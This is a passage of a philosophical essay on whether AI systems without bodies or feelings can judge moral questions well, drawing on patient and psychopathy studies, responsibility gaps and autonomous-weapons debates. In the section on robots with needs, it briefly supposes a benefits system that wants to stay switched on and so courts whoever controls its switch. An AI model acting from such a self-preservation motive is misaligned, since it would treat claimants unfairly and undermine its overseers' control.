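Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen of the scenarios had no moral content. The other 32 were moral dilemmas:

| Type of dilemma | Number | Example | Answers of the frontal patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference from the other groups |
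| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, as almost everyone else did |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Said yes more often than the other groups |

In the high-conflict dilemmas, the frontal patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. These ratios are rough because there were only six frontal patients, but they were more likely to say yes in all 13 dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites later studies that found a similar tendency in patients with frontal injuries and people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

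Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules, including one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. The patients answered like everyone else when the rules agreed, as in the case of abandoning a baby for convenience. But they lacked the horror that leads most people to refuse to harm one person to save others, so when the rules conflicted, they chose to save more lives.

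This is evidence against a strong version of the application claim, since people with severely reduced social emotion judged most of the moral scenarios normally. It supports a more limited version, in which emotion affects how people resolve conflicts between serious considerations, but it does not show that emotion improves their answers. A utilitarian would say that the patients judged better than the healthy group, because they more often chose to save the larger number in these dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients refused more often than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several, and their skin showed more emotional arousal as they decided. Greater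 emotion changed the verdicts here too, but whether it improved them depends on which moral theory is right.

The form of the question also creates a difficulty, because an answer to "Would you?" may not reveal what someone thinks is right. She can think it would be right to smother the baby and know that she could never do it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, report that what people say they would do can differ from what they judge to be right.

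The six patients cannot test the acquisition claim, because they were injured as adults, after learning right from wrong with intact emotions. People injured in infancy are a better test. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered frontal brain injuries before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, and unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review of such research, likewise connects early damage to this part of the brain with severe antisocial behaviour and a failure to correct it. This is the best clinical support for the acquisition claim, but two patients are very few, and the same injuries may have made it harder for them to learn from punishment or plan ahead. Both also had living bodies with working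 senses, so if they lacked something that moral learning requires, it was something in the brain that a body alone does not provide.

### People who have never felt pain

People with a rare nerve disorder are born unable to feel physical pain. If people understood others' pain only by recalling their own, those with the disorder should understand it very poorly. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared 12 of them with a control group in *Is pain the price of empathy?* According to The Neurocritic's blog post on the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the 12 flinched or grimaced at prolonged pinpricks, hard pinching or a temperature of 50°C.

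The patients did well on two of the three main tasks. They gave about the same answers as the controls when asked to rate how much various events would hurt someone else, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They were also about as likely as the controls to recognise pain in people's faces. They had difficulty with video clips that showed accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a boxer badly spraining an ankle, but left out the injured person's expressions and cries. The patients rated these injuries as significantly less painful than the controls did, and their ratings varied more from one patient to another.

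The result weakens the acquisition claim, at least for pain. People who had never felt pain knew what hurts and how much, presumably because others had told and shown them. The result supports the application claim only where the observer has to recognise suffering that nobody has expressed. At the benefits office, a caseworker who had never felt pain would understand a claimant who wrote that she was in agony and couldn't hold a pen, but might underestimate the pain of another who listed three fractured ribs and said no more.

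Patients who tended to share other people's emotions gave higher pain ratings, but the controls showed no such relationship. Danziger later scanned the brains of pain-insensitive people as they looked at pictures such as a finger caught in a pair of shears. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reported that two brain regions associated with pain responded much as they did in other people. But the patients who empathised most, unlike the controls, also showed high activity in areas involved in taking an emotional perspective. Danziger thinks that they may relate the injuries they see to their own emotional pain.

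Other research also suggests that people do not need a matching sensation to empathise. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a fake painkilling gel reduced the pain that 45 volunteers felt in their right hands. The researchers expected the volunteers to empathise less with pictures of injured right hands, but found no such effect. More experience of pain does not always bring more sympathy either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), people with spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern for others, and those in chronic pain seemed less inclined to respond helpfully to someone else's pain.

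A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that people born without pain have felt nearly everything else. They have been frightened, hungry, lonely and dependent on their parents. The studies show that a person can do without one feeling when she has many others, but a language model may have none. Studies of human beings cannot test that case, because every participant has a body and some feelings.

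### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Psychologists measure it on a scale, so people can have more or less of it. Psychopathic people have bodies and feel physical pain, but other people's distress affects them much less than it affects most people. Studying them is therefore a way to test whether someone who does not care about others can still know what is wrong.

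A common test of moral judgement is whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting another child would not. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that a small group of psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction. They treated the conventional rules as moral ones, saying that breaking them would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair thought the prisoners were trying to look reformed.

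To remove that incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told 109 offenders in advance that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012). An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

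Levy (2013) objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that the new instructions changed the task. Blair had asked prisoners for their own opinions, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked prisoners to predict what most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a culture whose morality she does not share. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the results, and that prisoners with the emotional traits of psychopathy in particular did worse.

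Levy's objection also applies to language models because of the facsimile problem, which is that a model could learn to sort acts as people do without sharing their moral views. But a benefits office mainly needs a system that sorts claims correctly, and the offenders' results suggest that intelligence without normal feeling is enough for much of that sorting.

Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounted for, about 2.6% and 1% respectively. The larger figure may exaggerate the deficit, because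 Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to make that sacrifice as the unusual answer, which utilitarians would often consider right.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) conclude that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care, which is the conclusion that best fits the caring claim. That may be a little too simple. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

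The deficits may also be greatest where feeling is most informative. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 students and local residents how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits tended to find the frightening remarks more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35. These traits were not significantly related to how much importance participants gave to harm on a separate questionnaire. The sample was small and the two measures differed in other ways, so Cardinale and Marsh then wrote matched scenarios in which a victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Across their three studies, they report that psychopathy affected judgements about causing fear but had little effect on those about causing physical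 harm.

Cardinale and Marsh also quote an imprisoned sex offender who was asked why he had no sympathy for his victims. He could tell that they were frightened but did not understand why it mattered, because "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". His answer illustrates the premise that seeing what matters requires having felt it. But people born unable to feel pain, who have even less relevant experience than he did, generally accept that other people's pain is bad. The difference may be that they sympathise with others and he did not. If so, concern for other people contributes more to moral judgement than having had the particular experience, and the question about machines is whether anything without a body could have such concern, or could judge as well without it.

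### Judging experiences one has never had

People often make good moral judgements about things they have not lived through. A male judge can recognise that an employer treated a pregnant woman cruelly, and a childless caseworker can see why a mother stayed at the hospital. Thousands of people protested when Facebook removed the picture of Kim Phúc, though probably very few of them had seen a napalm attack.

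Defenders of the argument reply that these people use experiences of a similar kind. Nearly everyone has been burned or has run from something frightening, and can imagine something much worse. This seems to be how people often do it. But the reply makes the second premise hard to test, because a defender can always find some related experience in any person who judges well. It also gives no reason to think imagination is the only way. The pain-insensitive patients seem to have learned how much a dentist's drill hurts from what others told them, and a language model has had access to more testimony about pain than any patient could read.

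### Learning from the records of other people's lives

A language model's training text includes medical case notes, war memoirs and letters from the bereaved. A defender of machine judgement can therefore argue that the model does depend on bodily experience, though the experience is other people's. The tests of advice and moral reasoning described earlier suggest that models have learned a good deal about ordinary moral cases from such text.

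The main weakness of these records is that people rarely write down what everyone with a body already knows. Few books explain how close to stand to a stranger at a cash machine, or when to steady a ladder that someone else is climbing. *EgoNormia* (2025), by MohammadHossein Rezaei, Yicheng Fu and colleagues, tested AI systems on this knowledge with 1,853 short videos of everyday activities, filmed from a participant's point of view. For each video, the system had to choose what the participant should do next and why. The norms included safety, privacy, politeness, cooperation and personal space, and the right choice sometimes depended on which of two norms mattered more. People scored 92%, and the best model in the original study scored 45%.

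That gap is much larger than the ones Kilov and colleagues found with written cases, as one would expect if bodily experience mattered, but it could have other causes. A model may misread a video because its vision is poor, and the AI-written answer options may be confusing. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the score doesn't show what current models can do. Most importantly, Rezaei and colleagues found that models did better when given relevant examples from the collection. Examples do not give a model a body, so at least part of what the models lacked was information that someone could record.

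The pain studies suggest a more lasting problem. A model that learns from what people express may recognise expressed suffering well but miss suffering that goes unexpressed. Someone could test this by writing pairs of late claims that describe the same injury, with a complaint about the pain in only one, and checking whether a model excuses both. If it did, that would count against the application claim more directly than any study of patients.

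### Robots with sensors and needs

The fourth premise may not stay true. Engineers already give robots cameras, touch sensors and batteries that run down. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed going further by building robots from soft, easily damaged materials. These robots would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, much as an animal does. Damasio and Man thought such a machine might come to have something like feelings, because things could go well or badly for it.

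Enactivists can reply that a low battery is a problem for the robot's owner, not for the robot. An animal has to keep rebuilding its own body or it dies, while a robot that runs out of power can be recharged a year later and carry on. A sensor can also register damage without causing pain, just as a freezer's thermostat registers cold without suffering. These are reasons to doubt that present robots feel, but they are weaker reasons to think that no machine ever could. Anyone who offers them also has to say how much self-maintenance is enough for feeling.

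Even a robot with real needs might not make better moral judgements. Psychopathic people have needs too, and they are dangerous partly because they pursue them without regard for anyone else. A benefits system that wanted to stay switched on would have a reason to please whoever controlled the switch, which could make it less fair to claimants. For a body to give a robot moral judgement, designers would also have to make the robot care about others, and nobody knows how to do that.

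### Partiality and disgust

Bodily feeling also makes people judge badly. According to *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, watching someone in pain makes an observer's own pain feel worse, and the effect is stronger when she likes the person. A caseworker who relied on such reactions would be more generous to claimants she liked. Disgust can be even less reliable. In a 2005 experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word such as "often". The volunteers then judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained the word, and a few even condemned a student for how he chose discussion topics, although he had done nothing wrong.

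Nussbaum thinks emotions are judgements of value, and that these judgements can be false. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that disgust is a poor basis for law, partly because majorities have used it to justify persecuting minorities. Her remedy is to criticise and educate emotions. A defender of embodiment can add that someone who felt nothing would lack pity as well as disgust, and pity often makes an official read a file a second time.

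A machine without a body may still have these faults. The model in Shaw and colleagues' experiment could not smell anything, but it made worse choices after reading about a foul smell. Training on human writing can also pass on prejudices that began in disgust. Developers can try to train a model to reproduce people's sympathy and not their disgust, but they would need moral judgement to tell which reactions to keep. An official's disgust at a stranger's food is irrelevant to the stranger's claim, but disgust at the state of a care home may be the first sign that someone is neglecting the residents.

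## Why some decisions might belong to people even if machines judged as well

Suppose a benefits office had a machine that judged late claims as well as its most careful caseworker. The machine would excuse a mother whose child was in hospital, recognise when a claimant had invented a funeral, and take an injury seriously even if the claimant had not complained about it. Nobody could object that it made more mistakes than people do, but this would not establish the legitimacy claim, that it is legitimate to let the machine decide. Critics can still argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for its mistakes, that people who rely on it stop understanding right and wrong, or that it shows no respect for the people it judges.

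### Acting for moral reasons

Imagine a soldier who joined the army because he wanted to kill people of a race he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemies whom any other soldier would have killed. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him into battle. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use examples of this kind to argue against autonomous weapons. They also imagine a soldier with no conscience, who is more like a machine because moral reasons do not move him at all. Their argument is roughly this:

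1. Whoever makes a life-or-death decision should act for the reasons that make it right.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. So something is wrong with letting a machine make such a decision, even if it decides correctly.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) defends the second premise. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which help and betray people as humans do but feel nothing. A moral zombie might move when a woman asks it to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks algorithms are similar. A robot that offers to carry heavy shopping is following an instruction, and the shopper's aching arms don't give the robot a reason to help, because nothing matters to it.

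Véliz adds that algorithms cannot question their purpose. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by searching the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. A human recruiter might decide this was wrong and resign. Developers now train language models to refuse some requests, so a current model might decline the work too. Véliz could answer that the refusal is just another trained output, but then her case depends on the model's lack of feeling rather than its inability to refuse.

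She considers the objection that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Her first reply is that programs can only follow substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a program that avoids making people cry, as a substitute for avoiding suffering, would refuse to vaccinate children. Its designers could add an exception, but the program would go wrong again in the next case they had not foreseen. This reply predicts that machines will judge badly, so it does not apply if they judge as well as people. Her other reply is that calling algorithms moral agents lets the people behind them escape blame. That may be a good reason not to call them agents, but it is not evidence about whether they act for reasons.

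*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines moral agency without mentioning feelings or other mental states. It requires an agent to be interactive (it changes in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", or which of its features an observer chooses to consider. The paper calls an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold and evil if any action violates it. A machine that decides benefits claims would qualify as an agent if it responded to claims, rechecked old files overnight and revised its own weights. If the threshold were never refusing a valid claim, one wrongful refusal would make the machine evil, and hardly any caseworker would count as good.

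*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that Floridi and Sanders give no reason to accept a definition of agency that ignores intention. The dispute is partly about terminology. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports that the philosopher Anthony Beavers distinguishes a moral agent, which does the right thing "however determined", from a responsible moral agent. A benefits machine could easily be a moral agent without being a responsible one. The difference matters to virtue ethicists, who hold that good behaviour alone does not make an agent virtuous. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes this point against John Danaher's "ethical behaviorism", arguing that what a machine does may reveal nothing about why it does it.

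Even if a machine cannot act for reasons, the people who install it can. Nobody minds that a smoke alarm does not care about fire, because the person who installed it did. Véliz herself calls algorithms tools. A tool has no motives, so the hateful soldier is a poor comparison for it, and so is the soldier without a conscience, who still has motives of his own.

A critic can reply that the installers' reasons are too general. The head of the benefits office may want fair decisions for everybody, but she has never heard of the mother who filed on day 43. If the machine refuses the mother's claim, nobody has considered her reasons and found them insufficient. Nobody considers the individual's reasons either when a law sets the pension age at 67 and a man of 66 gets nothing, yet few people think this wrongs him. So the argument needs a further premise about which decisions require someone to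 consider the individual, and killing is a more plausible example than a late form. Purves and colleagues allow that even for killing, other considerations, such as a large reduction in mistakes, could outweigh the objection.

### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers may be unable to foresee or control what it does. It can then cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, and the machine is not responsible either.

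Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that the aircraft might choose its own targets. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less the commander controls it. Blaming the aircraft would be pointless, since it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

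The usual answer is that designers and deployers can foresee more than this suggests. Suppose the benefits machine decides 10,000 late claims a year, and tests show that it wrongly refuses 1% of them. If the office chooses to use it anyway, it knows that about 100 claimants a year will be wrongly refused, though not which ones. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare the owner of such a machine to a dog owner, who can be responsible for a bite without having full control over the dog. They think regulation or convention can fill the gap in responsibility, and they describe a proposal to make all users of self-driving cars pay a tax or insurance premium that covers the risks to others.

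Insurance pays for the injury, but it does not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and Formosa and Ryan accept that collective insurance would leave it open for some people. However, there may also be nobody to punish when a person decides. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim after checking everything she could, she does not deserve punishment. If the machine is only as good as the caseworkers it replaces, they would also have wrongly refused about 100 claims, and many of those refusals would have been nobody's fault.

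The claimant loses someone who can answer to her for the decision. A caseworker can explain her reasoning, admit that she was wrong and be sorry. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, since they will make mistakes and need to improve. Blame could then help to correct a robot, just as a customer's complaint helps to correct a recipe. Véliz thinks punishing a robot would be only for show, because locking up a machine takes away nothing it values. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the common view that robots cannot be responsible as people are, but most people would probably not accept an apology from the current benefits machine as genuine.

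Someone from the office can still apologise for using the machine, as long as the office admits the decision was its own. The philosopher Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns against blaming AI for our own faults. Much of what looks like a responsibility gap may be an organisation's refusal to take responsibility. Such a refusal is a reason to make the organisation take responsibility, not a reason never to use the machine.

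Danaher has also argued that some gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients with equally good cases for getting it. Whichever patient she chooses, the other will die, and she may feel guilty for the rest of her life about a choice that had no right answer. If a machine chose, nobody would have to carry that guilt. This is a humane argument for delegating a few tragic choices, but it does not apply to the late claim, which has a better and a worse answer. An official who dislikes refusing people should not be able to use it as an excuse to delegate.

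### Moral testimony and the loss of skill

People rely on others for most of what they know about chemistry or train times, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Relying on others for moral views seems different. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Alison Hills described Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises ethical questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why it is.

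For Hills, understanding why something is wrong means being able to explain it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. Eleanor could not say whether eating oysters was wrong without asking her friend again. Hills thinks understanding matters because it lets people justify themselves to others and do the right thing for the right reasons. An official who refused claims because a reliable machine told her to would be in Eleanor's position, able to tell the claimant the verdict but not to defend it.

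David Enoch argued in 2014 that deferring to others is sometimes a duty. If a friend's moral judgement is more reliable than mine, and my mistake would harm someone else, I should not risk that person's interests for the sake of my own understanding. This is a powerful objection to relying on caseworkers, because a machine as good as the best of them is better than the rest, and an official's moral growth does not compensate a claimant for a bad decision.

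Hills can answer that people can take good advice seriously without obeying it blindly. Eleanor could ask her friend for reasons, test them and reach her own conclusion. An official could use a machine in the same way, and might understand hardship better as a result. But this takes time, which an office that bought the machine to save time might not give her. It also works only if the machine offers good reasons that she can assess.

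The loss may grow as more people defer to machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, worry about moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the decay of moral abilities that people no longer practise. They cite Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice and need it for a good life. Formosa and Ryan take the worry seriously but think it depends on how widely people use such machines, since one machine in a laboratory would deskill nobody. Even if machines decided many cases, people would still exercise judgement in their friendships, in choosing how to live, and perhaps in video games designed for the purpose. Formosa and Ryan say it would be "morally perverse" to refuse to build better decision makers just so that people could keep making worse choices.

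Nobody should have to suffer a bad decision so that an official can practise, but new caseworkers learn to recognise hardship by deciding late claims. If a machine decided them all for 20 years, the office might have no one left who could tell whether the machine's decisions were still good. Friendship and video games would not fully replace that experience, because they do not teach people which excuses claimants invent or how a hospital discharge letter usually reads. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and an office could reduce the risk by having trainees decide some cases and compare their answers with the machine's.

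### Respect and the right to a human decision

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain things even if they can. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called even asking this a "monstrous obscenity". He objected to replacing people with computers in any role that involves interpersonal respect, understanding and love.

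Weizenbaum expressed this more as a conviction than as an argument, but one can supply the premises. Some decisions affect a person so deeply that whoever makes them owes her recognition as a person. Only another person can give that recognition, so a machine that made such a decision would wrong her, however good its verdict. Leo XIV takes a similar view in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), writing that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person" (paragraph 198).

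The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day stand trial in the same court, and a caseworker might lose her job and have to claim benefits. A machine will never be in either position. This gives people a moral claim to a human decision, even if a machine could feel sympathy.

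Aziz Huq, another law professor, doubted that claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human decisions can be biased and obscure, and Huq thought people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Harcourt gives an example of how little a human presence can be worth. At a railway station, he saw a note taped to the back of a cash register instructing staff to smile when they gave change. A caseworker with four minutes per file and a script to read may not recognise the claimant as a person either.

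A defender of the right can reply that the office should then give her more time, just as a hospital whose nurses are too busy to be kind should hire more nurses rather than conclude that kindness is unnecessary. But a claimant who is ashamed of her debts might much prefer a machine to a clerk who lives on her street. If the purpose of the right is to show respect for her, she should be able to give it up, and an office that offered her a real choice would respect her more than one that insisted on a meeting. On this view, an office does wrong when it imposes the machine on someone who has good reason to want a person.

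### Mercy and the late claim

Leo XIV adds mercy to the case for human decisions. In paragraph 102 he warns that institutions may fully delegate decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations to automated systems. He objects that these systems lack mercy, forgiveness and the hope that a person can change. He fears this will create new forms of exclusion that are hard to challenge because they look neutral (paragraph 103).

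An official who excuses the mother whose child was in hospital gives her what she deserves, because she had good cause. Aristotle called this equity, which is different from mercy, and the imagined machine can supply it. An official shows mercy when she excuses a claimant who simply forgot. In 1988, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy posed a dilemma about mercy: giving someone leniency he deserves is only justice, but an official who gives it to someone who does not deserve it seems to be neglecting her duty. In Christ's parable of the labourers in the vineyard, a landowner pays a full day's wage to men who worked for an hour, and tells those who complain that he may do what he likes with his own money. A caseworker cannot say that, because the money belongs to the public.

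Discretion can also lead to large differences in how people in the same position are treated. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the decisions of American asylum judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Those judges were supposed to be applying the law rather than showing mercy, but a benefits office that told its caseworkers to be merciful could have a similar problem. The outcome for a claimant who forgot the deadline would depend on which caseworker handled her form, whereas the machine would at least treat identical claims alike.

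A defender of mercy can say that the second claimant has no complaint if the rule denied her the money and the first was merely lucky. This argument is more convincing when a private lender forgives a debt than when the state pays only one of two equally poor people. A better defence is that there can be good reasons to show mercy even to someone who does not deserve it. The claimant who forgot may lose her home without the payment, while another would only have to postpone a holiday. An official who excused only the one who might lose her home would be treating different cases differently, but a machine that judged as well as the official could recognise the difference too.

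Legislators can also put mercy into the rules. They might forgive everyone's first missed deadline, or tell the office to ignore missed deadlines more than two years old, which would express some hope that people change. Leo XIV describes compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions" rather than mere appearances, and such rules seem to fit that description. A machine could not offer kindness, however. Harcourt observes that a chatbot's ability to listen for hours is not a sign of patience, and its leniency would not be a sign that it cared about the claimant. A claimant may mind that, though she probably cares more about the payment.

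For the late claim, then, the claimant's interest in having a person answer to her for the decision is a stronger reason to keep people involved than mercy is. That interest matters mainly when the office refuses a claim, since hardly anyone whose claim succeeds demands to know who approved it. An office could therefore let the machine approve claims and leave refusals to people, though this would bring back some of the differences between caseworkers' decisions.

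### Autonomous weapons

The Red Cross usually defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on such weapons. His case rested partly on dignity. He argued that a decision to kill should involve a person who grasps what it means to end a life, and that a machine that kills based on sensor readings treats its victim as an object. Leo XIV also says it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, and that such systems reduce victims to data (paragraph 198). He requires that lethal force stay under effective, self-aware and responsible human control, and that investigators be able to reconstruct how each decision came about (paragraph 200).

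One difficulty for the dignity argument is that killing with older weapons does not seem to respect the victims either. An artillery crew may fire at coordinates on a map and never see the people it kills. A defender of the argument can reply that an officer chose those coordinates and could have decided not to fire. With an autonomous weapon, a commander may choose only an area and a type of target, and nobody decides that a particular person should die. But nobody decides that with a sea mine either, and a mine may sink a ship months after a crew laid it. Anyone who relies on the argument must either condemn sea mines too or explain how they differ.

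The more serious objection is that an accurate weapon could save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots need not shoot first out of fear, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins report his claim that robots would not rape or pillage. Suppose that human crews kill 50 civilians in every 1,000 strikes and an autonomous weapon would kill 30. An army that kept the human crews to preserve dignity would cause 20 more civilian deaths per 1,000 strikes. Those 20 people have dignity too, and they might reasonably ask why a human decision was worth more than their lives. If the figures were real, I would expect few of their relatives to be satisfied by the argument from dignity.

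Leo XIV has another argument that does not depend on how the victim is treated. He thinks AI makes armies more willing to use force because it makes conflict quicker and more impersonal. If the weapon in the example led the army to carry out 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000, it would kill 60 civilians rather than 50, despite its greater accuracy. Whether armies would behave this way is an empirical question that testing the weapon's accuracy cannot settle.

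Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its mandate is to propose elements of a possible agreement to a review conference due in November 2026. The mandate leaves open whether the agreement would be binding. Many states favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further consultations. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons.

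The question also caused a dispute in early 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

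Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his objection to fully autonomous weapons on reliability rather than dignity. He said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but allowed that they might one day be important for national defence. His objection would therefore disappear if a machine judged as well as a careful soldier. The government argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. The dispute was therefore partly about the machine's competence and partly about which people should set its limits. Leo XIV also raises the second question, writing that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few" (paragraph 107).

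### Whether to build artificial moral agents

If machines should not make some decisions, one might conclude that nobody should build machines to make moral decisions at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come close to this view. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions beyond safety, without a person's input at the time. They think nobody has given a good reason to build one, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

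Machine ethicists often say that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals, care homes and war zones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do. Machines can also prevent harm without moral reasoning, as a lift does when it has a sensor in its door.

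Formosa and Ryan agree about the lift, but they think safety is not enough when doing nothing would allow harm, when protecting one person endangers another, or when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. In such cases, the machine may need to make a moral judgement if a person cannot make it in time. An operator has time to consider Corti's warning, but nobody can make a judgement in the half second before a car crash.

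Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather restrict where unpredictable machines operate. AlphaGo often surprised its designers but could do no harm, because it only played the board game Go. Robbins later compared this to a dishwasher, which is safe partly because it works inside a box. For self-driving cars, the box would be a set of roads closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this could lead to more deaths, since people would have to rely on more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. A general-purpose language model is even harder to restrict, because users may ask it about a recipe and then about a dying parent. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements.

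They also disagree about several other reasons for building such agents:

| Reason | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| To win public trust | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to trust it | People can learn which principles a machine acts on and come to trust it |
| To judge better than people | Nobody has an agreed standard of moral truth by which to call a machine better | In a crash, a car could weigh moral considerations while a driver could only react |
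| To learn about ethics | Human morality depends on emotion, circumstances and evolution, so programming a theory reveals little about it | MedEthEx found a principle that its designers say nobody had stated before |

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car will not start if the driver has been drinking. They use the case to show how hard it is to define misuse. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol lock is no better, because it cannot consider her situation. It has the same fault as the 30-day rule. A machine that could recognise the emergency would be an improvement, even if it sometimes judged wrongly.

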